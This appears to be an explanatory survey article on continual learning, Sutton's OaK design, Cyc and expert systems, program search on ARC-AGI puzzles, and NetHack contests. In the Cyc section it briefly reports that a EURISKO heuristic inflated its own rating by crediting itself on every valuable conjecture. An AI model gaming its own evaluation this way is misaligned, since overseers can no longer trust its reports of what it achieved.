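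With this method, the network kept its ability to learn over at least 5,000 picture tasks. The ant, trained with the method and a small penalty on large weights, kept improving on the constant floor. Such a penalty alone helped in many cases, but some popular techniques, including the Adam training method, made the loss of learning ability worse.

Later work confirms the problem more clearly than the remedy. *Vision Transformers that Never Stop Learning* (2026) tested continual backpropagation on vision transformers, image networks of the same general design as LLMs, and found only marginal improvements. Methods that regulate the training updates did better than methods that replace units. *AltNet* (2025) studies the same failure in RL and notes that its precise cause is still unknown. Because the cause is unknown, a remedy that works in one kind of network may well fail in another.

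Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested whether larger networks avoid the problem. They trained small LLM-style networks on English, Chinese, French and five other languages in turn, 5 billion pieces of text at a time, and went round the cycle up to 48 times. After each round, they measured how quickly a copy of the network learned Vietnamese, then discarded the copy. All of the networks, from 5 million to 314 million parameters, eventually got slower at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest began to decline right after the first round, while larger ones held out longer and some improved for several rounds first. The number of language blocks before the decline began was roughly

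$$T=1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.83},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters. Doubling the size of a network therefore delays the decline by a bit less than 80%. For a network with a billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after about 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion pieces of text. That fits a 2025 study in which billion-parameter models adapted less well after more than 2 trillion.

The three smallest networks also lost some of their ability to learn when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, as LLMs normally do. But the changes were small, at most a few per cent at any model size, and the largest network was thousands of times smaller than the leading LLMs. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues didn't test any remedies. Their result makes it harder to treat the loss as a weakness specific to RL. LLM developers mostly avoid it by freezing the weights before release, but an agent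 that has to learn everything from its own experience can't do that.

### A world too big to finish learning

Sutton thinks freezing the weights is the field's central mistake. In a podcast conversation with Sequoia Capital, he and Khurram Javed, his co-founder at Oak Lab, base this on the big world hypothesis. The argument runs roughly as follows:

- The world is far more complex than any agent, if only because it contains other agents just as complex.
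- So an agent can hold only a rough approximation of it.
- Which approximation works best depends on the part of the world the agent is in, and that keeps changing.
- So an agent has to keep learning for as long as it operates.

Sutton, Anna Koop and David Silver showed in 2007 that an agent with limited capacity can gain from continued learning even if the world as a whole never changes. Suppose a receptionist robot can store only one number, its estimate of the chance that the next visitor speaks French. Half of each year's visitors speak French, but French-speaking and English-speaking groups come in alternate weeks. The best fixed estimate is one half, and a robot that uses it greets half the visitors in the wrong language. A robot that keeps adjusting its estimate to recent visitors is wrong only at the start of each week.

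The argument is strong up to its last step. A robot with fixed weights could do just as well as the adjusting one if it kept a list of recent visitors and had learned to consult it. LLM agents do something similar with their notes. Javed accepts that some of what an agent learns can be stored in such a memory, but argues that the weights have to change too. His example is people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet. Notes alone probably couldn't produce such a change, but many office jobs may never require one.

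Sutton and Javed also use the hypothesis to argue against training in simulators, which they regard as small, inaccurate worlds. Their interviewers object that several self-driving car companies get good results by training mostly in simulation and adjusting afterwards. Javed replies that engineers had to build those simulators and keep correcting them, and that an agent should build and correct its own. That would help wherever no simulator exists, but only if the agent can learn a good model by itself.

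Sutton's proposed design for such an agent is called OaK. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), a summary from the Alberta institute where Sutton works, lists three special features. Every component keeps learning. Every weight has its own step size, which controls how much a single experience can change it, and the agent learns these step sizes too. And the agent keeps creating its own abstractions, in five steps:

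1. It constructs a new feature of its experience. A household robot might come up with "the cupboard is open".
2. It sets itself the subtask of making that feature true.
3. It learns an option, a skill that achieves the subtask and then stops.
4. It learns a model of the whole skill, which predicts where the robot will end up and what reward it will collect on the way.
5. It plans with these models, so it can reason about opening the cupboard and fetching a cup without working through every movement of its arm.

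The results of planning lead to new features, and the cycle starts again. The separate step sizes are meant to prevent forgetting. If most weights have tiny step sizes, a surprising experience changes only the few weights that should change. Sutton says that this, combined with the new units that continual backpropagation constantly adds, makes forgetting "totally curable". Javed adds that developers couldn't apply this method to an existing LLM, because the network has to learn its step sizes from the beginning, along with everything else.

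Researchers have tested several of these parts separately:

| Part of OaK | Closest test | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| New units throughout learning | Continual backpropagation, 2024 and 2026 | Prevented the loss of learning ability in image tasks and a simulated ant; helped little in vision transformers |
| A learned step size for each weight | NetworkIDBD, Oak Lab's first published algorithm | Learned real patterns in noisy data that defeated standard training |
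| Subtasks and options the agent finds itself | Wayfarer, 2026 | Record results among single-stream agents on ten hard Atari games |
| Models of options, and planning with them | Sutton and colleagues, 2023 | Made planning more efficient in small grid worlds |

The evidence for the step sizes comes from Oak Lab itself, as reported in The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*. Wayfarer is related to OaK but differs from it. Wayfarer learns from a large store of past experience, while Oak Lab wants agents that learn from each moment as it comes. It has no models of its options and doesn't plan with them. It also finds its skills with a fixed method that looks for slowly changing features, so it can't decide for itself what kind of feature is worth having.

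MuZero learned a model and planned with it on Atari and board games, so Sutton's claim that nobody in the field has yet done this is too strong. Javed's narrower claim, that nobody has done it with abstractions the agent discovered for itself, holds up better, because MuZero predicts one move at a time. Sutton describes the state of the whole design as "a vision and inklings". The loss of learning ability may be an engineering problem, since simple changes already prevent it in some networks. The field still seems to lack an idea for how to invent useful abstractions and plan with them, since tests of this so far cover either large games without planning or planning in tiny worlds.

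## What symbolic systems have achieved, from hand-written rules to program search

Symbolic AI starts from abstractions that people already have, so the machine doesn't have to invent them. A programmer who writes "if the patient is allergic to penicillin, prescribe something else" supplies the concepts of a patient, an allergy and a drug in one line, and the machine can use them at once. But people have to write every such rule or find a way for the machine to write them. Researchers have been writing them by hand for about fifty years.

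### Expert systems

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford University in the 1970s, used hand-written rules about bacterial infections. It worked backwards from a question. To find out whether a patient had a staphylococcus infection, it looked for rules with that conclusion, then for the facts those rules required, and asked the doctor for anything it couldn't work out. Under one rule, roughly, an organism that is round, stains a certain way and grows in clumps is staphylococcus, with a strength of 0.7. When two rules with strengths $a$ and $b$ supported the same conclusion, MYCIN combined them as $a+b(1-a)$, so 0.7 and 0.4 gave 0.82.

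In a 1979 test, eight specialists judged treatments for ten meningitis patients without knowing which ones came from a computer program, MYCIN. They rated 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's medical faculty. The sample was small, but MYCIN was competitive with experts at this one job. It never went into routine use, partly because a consultation meant typing answers for half an hour.

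Companies had more success with narrower problems. The computer maker DEC used a program called XCON to work out which parts each customer's order needed, and the program reportedly saved about \$40 million a year. It was also expensive to maintain. In 1987 its maintainers reported that it had about 6,200 rules and that roughly half of them changed every year because DEC kept changing its products.

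Expert systems were also brittle: they failed badly just outside their subject. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a paper on the Cyc project, gives the example of a program for diagnosing skin diseases. If told that an old car has reddish spots, the program might diagnose measles because it has no rule saying that cars don't get diseases. In *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2025) blame the decline of rule-based AI on the need to write new rules for every task, along with slow computation and trouble with messy data.

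### Cyc: forty years of writing down common sense

Cyc was the most determined attempt to overcome brittleness. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, had first tried to build programs that made discoveries on their own. His AM program (1976) started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It arrived at prime numbers and then stopped producing interesting results. Its successor, EURISKO, could also invent new rules of thumb. One of these quickly got a very high rating because it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. EURISKO eventually stalled too, and Lenat concluded that a program can't learn much unless it starts with a great deal of knowledge.

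In 1984 Lenat set out to supply that knowledge by hand. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, planned to encode a one-volume encyclopedia, together with everything its writers had assumed their readers already knew. They estimated that the 30,000 articles, mostly one paragraph long, would take about 150 person-years at one paragraph per person per day, spread over roughly a decade.

The unstated knowledge turned out to be the hard part. Lenat and colleagues discuss the sentences "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." To connect them, a reader has to know that Wellington was still alive, that news of famous people travels, and that people take an interest in their old enemies. Cyc's staff collected such facts by looking for places where a text relied on them. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", the reader knows the head is the horse's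 because horses have heads and barns don't. The staff then stated each fact as generally as they could, in this case perhaps as "animals have heads".

A general rule can replace millions of specific ones. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, point out that writing a separate rule for each pair of the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, such as "a moose is not a mouse", would take about 100 million rules. The staff instead linked Cyc to the standard biological classification and added one rule: if neither of two groups contains the other, assume that nothing belongs to both.

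Lenat and Marcus illustrate Cyc's reasoning with a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? The answer needs six rules:

1. A person's daughter is one of their children.
2. People love their children.
3. Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment.
4. Someone who sees an event knows who did what.
5. Finding out that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy.
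6. When something makes you happy, you smile.

In logical notation, rule 2 is

$$\forall x\,\forall y\;\big(\text{person}(x)\wedge\text{parent}(x,y)\Rightarrow\text{loves}(x,y)\big).$$

The program starts by assuming that the person is not smiling. It combines rules 1 and 2 to get "people love their daughters", then combines that with the situation to get "this person loves this child". After about six more steps, it derives that the person is smiling, which contradicts the starting assumption, so the assumption must be false. The chain of steps also serves as the explanation if someone asks why.

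However, each rule is true only by default. If each of the six rules held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold only about 74% of the time. Lenat and Marcus say that Cyc often produces arguments with a hundred steps. Even if each step were 99% reliable, a chain that long would hold only about 37% of the time. To deal with this, Cyc compares the arguments for and against each answer, but this helps only where someone has entered the rules for both sides.

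Speed was an even bigger problem. Cyc had a general theorem prover that could in principle draw every conclusion that follows from its rules, but it was so slow that it timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and the team turned it off in about 2010. Cyc relied instead on specialised reasoners for jobs such as balancing chemical equations or following chains like "Austin is in Texas, which is in the United States". It had 20 of these in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. When Cyc was too slow at a new application, the team asked human experts what shortcuts they used and often wrote another reasoner, so much of Cyc's reasoning ended up being written by hand, like its knowledge.

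Lenat expected hand-writing to be temporary. Once Cyc knew enough, it would learn by reading and eventually by running its own experiments. His forecasts can now be compared with what happened:

| Year | Assertions in Cyc | What Lenat expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Just begun | Most of an encyclopedia, and the common sense behind it, within about a decade |
| 1995 | About 1 million | Great progress in learning and in understanding language over the next ten years |
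| 2001 | About 1.5 million | 100 million assertions by 2007, with volunteers adding them over the internet |
| 2023 | Tens of millions | A trustworthy general AI that joins systems like Cyc to LLMs |

Cyc's target size also varied. *Cyc*, a 1990 article on the project's first five years, put it at about 100 million axioms, which Cyc never reached. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, described a million as the critical mass after which learning would take over, but Cyc passed a million axioms and learning did not take over. In 2023 people were still checking each new axiom by hand, and by then the project had taken about 2,000 person-years. Tsai (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, quotes an essay by Yuxi Liu that puts the cost at \$200 million and the final size at about 30 million assertions.

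Cyc had paying customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system for the Cleveland Clinic that found patients for medical studies and showed its reasoning. Lenat later said that this project needed about 120,000 new assertions, but that 95% of the assertions used to answer queries were already in Cyc. This is the best evidence that Cyc's general knowledge was reusable, although it comes from Lenat himself. Doctors had to phrase their questions in a restricted style and choose among suggested translations.

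Independent evidence is scarce. In a pilot study that began in 2002, Cycorp, the company that ran Cyc, and two other teams encoded 70 pages of a chemistry textbook. According to Semantic MediaWiki's *Project Halo*, their systems did about as well as the median student on questions like those in American Advanced Placement exams, but the encoding cost about \$10,000 a page.

Davis (2016), in *Evaluating CYC*, reported that AI researchers, including many specialists in representing knowledge, generally regarded Cyc as "a very elaborate failure". Davis, who works on common-sense reasoning, was less certain. Almost everything in Cyc was presumably true, but outsiders couldn't measure how much of common sense was missing, and its makers had published very few examples of what it could do. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025)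 suggests that Cyc had so little influence partly because it was a closed system. Secrecy might explain why few researchers used Cyc, but not why it never began to learn by reading, since its own staff had full access.

Lenat's premise that AI needs a large stock of knowledge about the world has held up well, and Wolfram (2023) wholeheartedly agrees with it in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*. But Lenat was wrong about where the knowledge had to come from. In 1995 he used the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence" to argue that statistics about words could not settle what "they" refers to. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), co-written by Davis, reported that language models further trained on such questions had exceeded 90% accuracy by 2019, without anyone having written down what police or demonstrators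 are like.

### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton drew a general conclusion from cases like these in a short 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*:

- Researchers build what people know about a problem into their systems, and at first this helps.
- Later the built-in knowledge stops helping and even gets in the way.
- Meanwhile computing power becomes much cheaper, so general methods that can use more of it, namely search and learning, overtake the hand-built systems.
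- So researchers should build in ways of discovering knowledge, rather than the knowledge itself.

His main examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Cyc fits the pattern well, since its growth depended on people and faster computers couldn't remove that limit. Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams usually got less done in total because the work became less coherent.

Sutton's lesson generalises from a handful of fields, and some of the successful systems in them kept a symbolic part. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, reprinted from Nature in 2025, notes that the chess program Stockfish combines a neural network with a search through a tree of legal moves. In the same article, Sutton says that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, says she will use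 anything that makes her robots better, though she thinks Cyc's attempt to turn common sense into mathematics was almost surely a bad idea.

The strongest reply is that Sutton's lesson is about handcrafting, which symbolic AI doesn't always need. Sutton names search as one of the two methods that scale, and a computer can search for rules as well as for chess moves. A system that found its own rules would use more computing power to find better ones, as the lesson recommends, and people could still read them. Jiayuan Mao, who studied with Kaelbling, hopes for systems that also invent their own symbols. The strength of this reply depends on how much people still have to supply before the search can start.

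### Soar, NARS and OpenCog Hyperon

Cognitive architectures are attempts to build a whole mind from a fixed set of general mechanisms. Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began in the early 1980s, is one of the oldest. A Soar agent has a working memory that describes its current situation and a store of if-then rules that propose and compare actions. If a kitchen robot's rules propose both washing a pan and drying a plate but don't rank them, Soar treats the tie as a new problem. It might simulate each action, find that the plate is blocking the sink, and choose to dry the plate first. It then saves the result as a new rule, so the same tie won't arise again.

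The best-known test of Soar was a US military exercise in 1997, in which Soar programs flew more than 700 simulated aircraft missions in 48 hours. The programs relied on more than 5,000 hand-written rules for flying and air combat. This was impressive for an expert system, but weak evidence of general intelligence. More recent Soar agents have learned dozens of simple games and puzzles from a person's instructions, though they also relied on a good deal of built-in knowledge.

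NARS, which Pei Wang has developed since the 1990s, is a reasoning system for situations where there is never enough knowledge or time. It attaches two numbers to each statement. If $w$ is the amount of evidence and $w^+$ the part that supports the statement, then in the usual version

$$f=\frac{w^+}{w},\qquad c=\frac{w}{w+1},$$

where $f$ is the frequency and $c$ the confidence. After four swans, three of them white, "swans are white" has a frequency of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.8. After forty swans, thirty of them white, the frequency is the same but the confidence is 0.98. In 2023 Ali Beikmohammadi and Sindri Magnússon compared a version of NARS with Q-learning in small simulated environments. They found it competitive, especially where actions had partly random results. That is a respectable result, but against a basic algorithm and on problems of about the difficulty of the corridor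 example.

OpenCog Hyperon, led by Ben Goertzel, is the most ambitious of the three. It stores facts and programs in one large network, and programs can rewrite any part of that network, including themselves. Its publications have mostly described its design and components. ARC Prize's *Results* lists no scores for any of the three systems from June to November 2026. Their developers may never have entered, so the missing scores don't show that the systems would do badly. But an architecture meant to be general should be able to take a test its designers didn't write, and without such results, only the design supports the claim that it is general.

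### Program search on one small puzzle

Program search leaves the writing of rules to a computer, and the grid puzzles of the ARC-AGI tests show how it works. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of grids, before and after, and the solver has to find the hidden rule and apply it to a new grid. Here is a tiny puzzle of the same kind, with 0 for black, 1 for grey and 2 for blue:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}0&0&2\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&2\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

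The new grid has one grey cell in the bottom-left corner.

Suppose the designers supply a vocabulary of five operations. "Mirror" swaps left and right, "flip" swaps top and bottom, "turn" rotates the grid a quarter-turn clockwise, "drop" lets coloured cells fall to the bottom, and "paint" changes grey to blue. A program is a sequence of these operations.

The computer tries the shortest programs first. None of the five one-step programs works, because only "paint" produces blue and it leaves the cell where it is. Four of the 25 two-step programs fit the first example: "mirror" and "paint" in either order, and "turn" and "paint" in either order. In the second example, "turn" wrongly sends the cell to the middle of the top row. That leaves the two programs that combine "mirror" and "paint", and both put a blue cell in the bottom-right corner of the new grid.

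Two examples can't prove that this is the right rule. If the vocabulary also included conditions, the program "mirror and paint, but erase anything in the bottom row" would fit both examples and leave the new grid blank. Program search would reject it because it is longer. A common method is to give each program a weight that shrinks with its length. With five operations, a two-step program gets $5^{-2}$, or 1/25, and a four-step program gets 1/625. This is a practical version of the preference for simple hypotheses in Hutter's AIXI, with a small fixed vocabulary in place of all possible programs.

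The difficulty is the number of candidates. With $b$ operations there are $b^L$ programs of length $L$. This puzzle's vocabulary gives only about 10 million programs of length 10. A vocabulary rich enough for varied puzzles might have 100 operations, which gives 100 million programs of length 4. A computer that tested a million programs a second would get through those in under two minutes, but would need 12 days for length 6 and about 3 million years for length 10.

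Designers can shrink the search considerably. They can skip programs that duplicate others, since mirroring twice restores the original, or use the examples to pick out the operations that seem relevant and try only those. They can also add larger operations, so that the right program is shorter. Each of these methods depends on prior knowledge of what kinds of rule to expect.

### Learning the vocabulary and learning the game

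DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues described in 2021, adds operations to its own vocabulary. Suppose it has five operations, several puzzles have needed "mirror" followed by "paint", and a new one needs "mirror", "paint" and "drop". The new solution is one of 125 three-step programs. If DreamCoder makes "mirror-and-paint" a single operation, the solution becomes one of only 36 two-step programs. But the larger vocabulary slows the search for any program that doesn't use the new operation. If that program has six steps, the number of candidates roughly triples, from 15,625 to 46,656. DreamCoder therefore adds an operation only if doing so reduces the total length of the vocabulary and all the solutions found so far.

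DreamCoder alternates between solving problems, extending its vocabulary in this way, and training a small neural network to guess which operations a problem needs. The network practises on problems that DreamCoder has already solved and on new ones that DreamCoder creates by running random programs. In one experiment, DreamCoder started with basic arithmetic and list operations and was given examples of 60 physical laws and formulas. It built operations for working with vectors, used them to express the laws, and after eight rounds had found 93% of the laws and formulas.

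This is good evidence that a system without language pretraining can build useful abstractions on top of those it was given. It also needs a lot of computation. In another experiment, DreamCoder started from a very basic programming language and rediscovered standard tools for working with lists, using about a year of processor time spread over 64 processors. DreamCoder also learned each subject separately, from problems that people had chosen, so nothing it learned about physics helped it draw pictures.

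Program search can also find the rules of a game. In 2021 Pedro Tsividis and colleagues presented EMPA, an agent that learns a new game by searching for the program that runs it. When the player's character touches a yellow square and the square disappears, EMPA's candidate rules might include "touching yellow destroys it" and "yellow things vanish after a while", and it raises the probability of those that fit. It explores to find out which rule is right, then plans by simulating the game with its current best guess. On 90 simple video games, EMPA learned about as quickly as human players, within minutes of play. Deep RL agents needed hundreds or thousands of times as much experience.

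EMPA comes closer to human learning speed on new games than any agent trained from scratch, but it starts with a great deal of knowledge. It receives a list of objects and their positions instead of raw pixels. It also describes games in the same small language the researchers used to define them, which human players aren't given, so the true rules are always among its candidates. The result shows how fast learning can be when the right vocabulary is available, but not how a system could get one for an office or a hospital.

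### The static ARC puzzles

François Chollet released the first set of grid puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle has its own rule, so nobody can write the rules in advance, and each gives only two to six examples, too few to train an ordinary neural network. The rules use only ideas that nearly all people share, such as counting, movement and sameness. This makes the puzzles unusually well suited to program search, because a designer can guess most of the operations that the programs will need.

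A program search by Johan Sonder Wind won the first large contest, in 2020. He wrote 142 grid transformations, and the program searched for useful combinations up to four steps deep. It solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. All the contest entries together solved 49%, which suggested that many puzzles could be solved by making enough guesses. LLMs were doing no better at the time. ARC Prize notes that scores on the test improved little for five years, while developers made base LLMs 50,000 times larger.

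That changed in late 2024, when systems began adapting to each puzzle as they worked on it, either by searching for solutions or by briefly training on the puzzle's examples. *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper that introduced the successor test, reports that the 2024 contest winners scored 53.5% on the first test and another team scored 55.5%. Both teams started from pretrained language models. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, soon scored higher.

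ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, leaves out puzzles that brute-force search could solve, and most of its puzzles combine two or more rules. Willison (2025) quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying at the launch that LLMs without extended reasoning scored 0% and public reasoning systems scored in single digits, although at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. Wind's 2020 program solved about 1.6% of the puzzles.

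Small neural networks trained only on puzzles have done surprisingly well. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won the top paper award in ARC Prize's 2025 contest, has only 7 million parameters. Its designer, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, trained it to repeatedly improve a draft answer and some working notes. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Its training set included the example pairs from the test puzzles, in many recoloured and rotated versions, so a new puzzle requires more training. Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, who took third place, trained a fresh network of 76,000 parameters on each puzzle alone, looking for the most compact description of it. They solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1 and about 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

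These networks are not symbolic, but they show that a network can make some progress on unfamiliar puzzles without being large or training on human text.

The strongest recent purely symbolic result comes from AlexNot, a program search with no neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes how it looks for the program that best compresses a puzzle, balancing the program's errors against its length. For the small puzzle above, "mirror, paint" would beat both a shorter program that gets cells wrong and a longer one that lists every grid separately. AlexNot maintains a varied population of candidate programs, alters them at random and keeps the better ones, rather than trying every program in order. Hand-written pattern detectors suggest promising changes. It outputs a set of likely answers, and a person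 can read the program behind each.

AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (13.33%), using 30 seconds of processor time and \$0.000035 per puzzle. NVARC, the 2025 contest winner, scored 24.0% on hidden puzzles at about \$0.20 each, more than 5,000 times the cost. Together they scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, but the gain over NVARC alone is uncertain because the scores may come from different sets of puzzles. The combination is a hybrid because NVARC is built on a small pretrained language model.

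| System | Language pretraining | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind's program search (2020) | No | About 20%, hidden set | About 1.6%, hidden set |
| One small network per puzzle (2025) | No | 20%, public set | About 4%, public set |
| Tiny Recursive Model (2025) | No | About 45%, public set | About 8%, public set |
| AlexNot (2026) | No | Not given | 13.33%, public set |
| AlexNot with NVARC (2026) | Yes, in NVARC | Not given | 31.53%, contest leaderboard |
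| Claude Opus 4.6 with added software (February 2026) | Yes | Not given | 85.28%, public set |
| GPT-6.2 (November 2026) | Yes | 98.5%, hidden set | 95.8%, hidden set |

ARC Prize reports a score of 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, on different puzzles from those on which AlexNot scored 13.33%, but that difference can't account for much of the gap. In February 2026 the company Symbolica reported in *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* that an agent using Claude Opus 4.6, an older LLM, scored 85.28% on the public set that AlexNot used. That agent writes and runs code while working on a puzzle, so it also uses explicit programs. The scores of LLM systems on ARC-AGI-2 rose from single digits to above 95% in 20 months.

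AlexNot's advantage is efficiency. It needs no training data and almost no computing power, and it can process all 240 hidden puzzles in under five minutes on the contest's hardware. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, this efficiency counts strongly in AlexNot's favor, although its built-in detectors count against it. The approach also works beyond grids to some extent. A variant recovered known equations in physics, the life sciences and business from sparse, noisy measurements. But equations, like grid puzzles, have a compact vocabulary that people already know how to write down.

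LLMs also helped make AlexNot. Anthropic's Claude models assisted with the code and the research, though the finished program contains no LLM. Case and Danger call their system a proof of concept and don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. They propose next combining it with DreamCoder's growing vocabulary and with LLMs that write code.

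## Contests between reinforcement learning, symbolic programs and language models

The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles give the solver all the evidence at the start, and nothing the solver does affects what it sees next. In most jobs, people have to act, watch what happens and change their plans. Two games, NetHack and ARC-AGI-3, also require this, and agents of every kind have played both. Hand-written programs easily won the main NetHack contest, while LLMs went from below 1% to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in eight months.

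### NetHack in 2021

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 whose screen consists of letters and symbols. The player must descend through about 50 levels, find an amulet and carry it back to the surface. The program generates a new dungeon for every game, there are hundreds of kinds of monsters and objects, and a player who dies has to start again. A winning game lasts tens or hundreds of thousands of turns. Even experienced players rely on long, fan-written guides.

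In 2021 a team led by Facebook's AI researchers ran the NetHack Challenge, a contest open to any kind of agent. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that 483 entrants registered. In the final phase, each submission played 4,096 games with characters of varying race and profession. The organisers ranked entries by games won and then by median score. No entry won a game, so the median score decided the ranking.

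Hand-written programs took the top three places. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of RAPH, the best entry in the neural category. RAPH was itself a hybrid, in which hand-written rules chose among skills such as eating, exploring and fighting, and a network trained by RL handled only the fighting. The entries that learned by RL still improved nearly fivefold on the median score of the organisers' own agent from the year before.

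Even AutoAscend was weak by human standards. Hambro and colleagues described 5,300 points as only just above a beginner's score, while people who win the game average 6.98 million. AutoAscend did best with strong characters such as the Valkyrie, but only one in 20 of its Valkyrie games passed 30,000 points.

AutoAscend switches between strategies, each a routine for one kind of situation. If a monster appears while its character is exploring a level, the program switches to combat, and if the character is seriously wounded in combat, it switches to emergency healing. In combat it scores each of 34 possible actions, such as hitting or shooting in each direction, and takes the one with the highest score. The character eats safe, fresh corpses until it is full, eats its rations when it gets hungry, and prays when it is about to faint, but never twice within 500 turns. The program's designers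 report that these food rules made a significant difference, especially for characters who are poor fighters.

Hambro and colleagues say the gap exists partly because a programmer can easily write down a plan such as "find Minetown", a town inside the dungeon. An RL agent has to discover such a plan through single key presses, with 113 keys to choose from and few rewards. Programmers could also use the information about armour and monsters in fan guides, but nobody had a good way to give that knowledge to an RL agent. The programs also kept track of facts over thousands of turns, whereas RL agents had trouble connecting an action to a result that came much later.

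### Can a network learn to copy the winner?

In *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) tested some of these explanations by training networks to imitate AutoAscend. They recorded more than 100,000 of its games, about three billion moves, and labelled each move with the strategy AutoAscend was following. A network that copied AutoAscend perfectly would get the same score, so any shortfall would have to come from the learning.

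One network learned only to predict the next move. Another first predicted the strategy, then chose a move using a part of the network reserved for that strategy, and its median score was about 50% higher. Adding parameters to the first network in the same place did not improve its score, so the gain must have come from the structure rather than the size. This supports the idea that a lack of plans was holding the learners back, although the plans here came from AutoAscend's programmers.

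Switching to a larger network of the kind LLMs use also helped, as did further practice by RL. The best agent's median score was 127% higher than that of earlier fully neural agents when it learned only from recordings, and 25% higher when it could also practise. It still scored well below AutoAscend.

Piterbarg and colleagues also found that scores grew with the number of recorded games, following a power law with a small exponent. If the score grew as $D^{0.1}$, for example, where $D$ is the amount of data, ten times as much data would raise the score by about 26%, and a tenfold increase in score would take ten billion times as much data. They concluded that more data alone would not solve the game. This conclusion is convincing for networks that copy a fixed set of recordings, but the experiments were small (the team trained its early networks for 48 hours on one GPU), and a network that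 copies AutoAscend is unlikely to become better than AutoAscend.

### LLMs at NetHack in 2026

The LLMs that researchers have tested play NetHack badly, although they ought to have a large advantage over the agents of 2021. Their training data presumably contains a good deal about the game, including the guides, so researchers should mostly not need to supply the players' knowledge.

Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, had 14 LLMs play NetHack, including GPT-5 and several open models. The models averaged 84 points when they chose individual key presses, and 318 when they could use a library of 78 hand-written skills, such as exploring the level or fighting a nearby monster. The symbolic program AutoAscend averaged 8,166 in the games that Piterbarg and colleagues recorded, about 26 times the LLMs' average with skills. The two studies set up the game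 somewhat differently, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

GPT-5, the strongest of the 14 models, reached the fourth level of the dungeon in 84% of games with the skills and in 3% without them. The skills also cut the average cost of a game by about 86%, because the model was needed only when one skill ended and another had to begin. When no skill suited the situation, a model that could also press individual keys sometimes found a way out. In one game a guard wanted GPT-5 to drop its gold, which no skill could do. After several failed attempts, GPT-5 dropped the gold by pressing the keys itself.

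Cupiał and colleagues also trained two small LLMs on NetHack by RL, using the change in score as the reward. The better one, Qwen-3.5-4B, went from 36 points to 335 with key presses and from 216 to 675 with skills. It reached 1,016 when it learned from a larger LLM's games before RL. So language pretraining, hand-written skills, imitation and RL each helped, but the best score was still about an eighth of AutoAscend's average. Cupiał and colleagues say these agents don't come close to solving NetHack.

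LLMs also struggle to keep track of facts over a long game. In *AUTOMEM*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter model a folder of files for notes. A stronger LLM read through whole games, found where the notes had failed and rewrote the software that managed them. In one case the map file had filled up with thousands of duplicate entries. The small model's progress, scored from 0 to 100% based on how deep a character gets and how experienced it becomes, rose from 0.42% to 1.57% without any change to its weights, and to 1.85% after training on its own good decisions about notes.

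The much larger Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2.0% on that scale, Gemini 3.1 Pro 2.6% and the older Gemini 3 Pro 6.8%. Each model played only five games, too few to rank them reliably, but none got far into the game.

The 2021 winner is still well ahead of the LLMs in these two studies, but neither study included models released since the summer of 2026. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that a score near zero can quickly become outdated.

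### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small handmade games, described in ARC Prize's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. The player starts without knowing the rules or the goal, and has to work out from the screen what the keys do and what counts as winning.

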